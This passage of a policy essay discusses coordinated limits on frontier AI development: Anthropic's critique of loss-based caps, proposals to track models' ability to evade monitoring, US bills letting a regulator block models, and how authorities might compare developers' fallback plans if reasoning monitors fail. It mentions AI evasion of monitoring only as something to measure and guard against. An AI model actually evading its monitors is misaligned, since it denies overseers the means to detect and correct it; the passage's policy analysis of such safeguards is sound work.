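Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in response. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea of shared measures but points out that pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, leaves out later reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would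 have stopped the less capable model first.

Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a limit meant to reduce risk could lead every developer to rely more on the same fragile method. Similarly, a target for European banks' capital ratios after 2011 led many to cut lending instead of raising capital.

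He also suggests tracking models' capability after all their training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Tracking their ability to evade monitoring would be the most useful in a shared failure. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, each developer would stay below a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a particular milestone. If researchers then found that everyone's monitors were unreliable, all the developers below the limit would have to wait, and none would gain an advantage. The limit would apply to each developer's next model, so developers would also need to agree on when to restrict or withdraw models already above it.

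### Letting a government block models

A government could impose a joint stop without waiting for developers to agree. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the US government had twice restricted or delayed access to leading models within about five weeks, so an imposed stop is a practical possibility.

Three proposals in the US Congress would go further, though none had become law by 4 December. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not begin for 18 months.

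A regulator's power to block models would remove much of the penalty for stopping, at least among American companies. It wouldn't stop a foreign developer from releasing its own model or recall published weights. A regulator that blocked every provider on the same day would leave customers with no provider to switch to. It could instead let a few providers keep serving hospitals and other essential users, under tight restrictions, while the rest made repairs. To choose those providers well, it would need to know in advance which had the most reliable fallback models and enough spare capacity.

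### Who could compare the developers' plans

Nobody appears to have all the leading developers' fallback plans, partly because the companies haven't published plans in the form banks use. The EU's AI Office comes closest, since developers that sign the safety part of the Code of Practice must give it their safety frameworks. The ECB is in a similar position with large banks, but the developers' frameworks mostly cover when a developer needs safeguards, not which reviewer it would call or where its customers would go. The AI Office's collection is also incomplete because Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

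METR will learn about failures at two companies, though its reviews cover past incidents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company intends to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. If competitors admitted the same evaluators, they could notice when two companies relied on the same contractor or safeguard. The evaluators would need permission to compare what they had seen, since developers guard the details of their training. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, calls for common measurements and incident reports, which would make comparison easier.

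An authority could start with a much smaller exercise than the Bank of England's system-wide ones. It could ask five developers, in confidence, to suppose that their reasoning monitors no longer work, and ask each what it would switch off, which earlier model it would use and who would check the repair. If all five named METR to check the repair, or if each expected its customers to move to the other four, the authority would have found a conflict that no developer could see alone.
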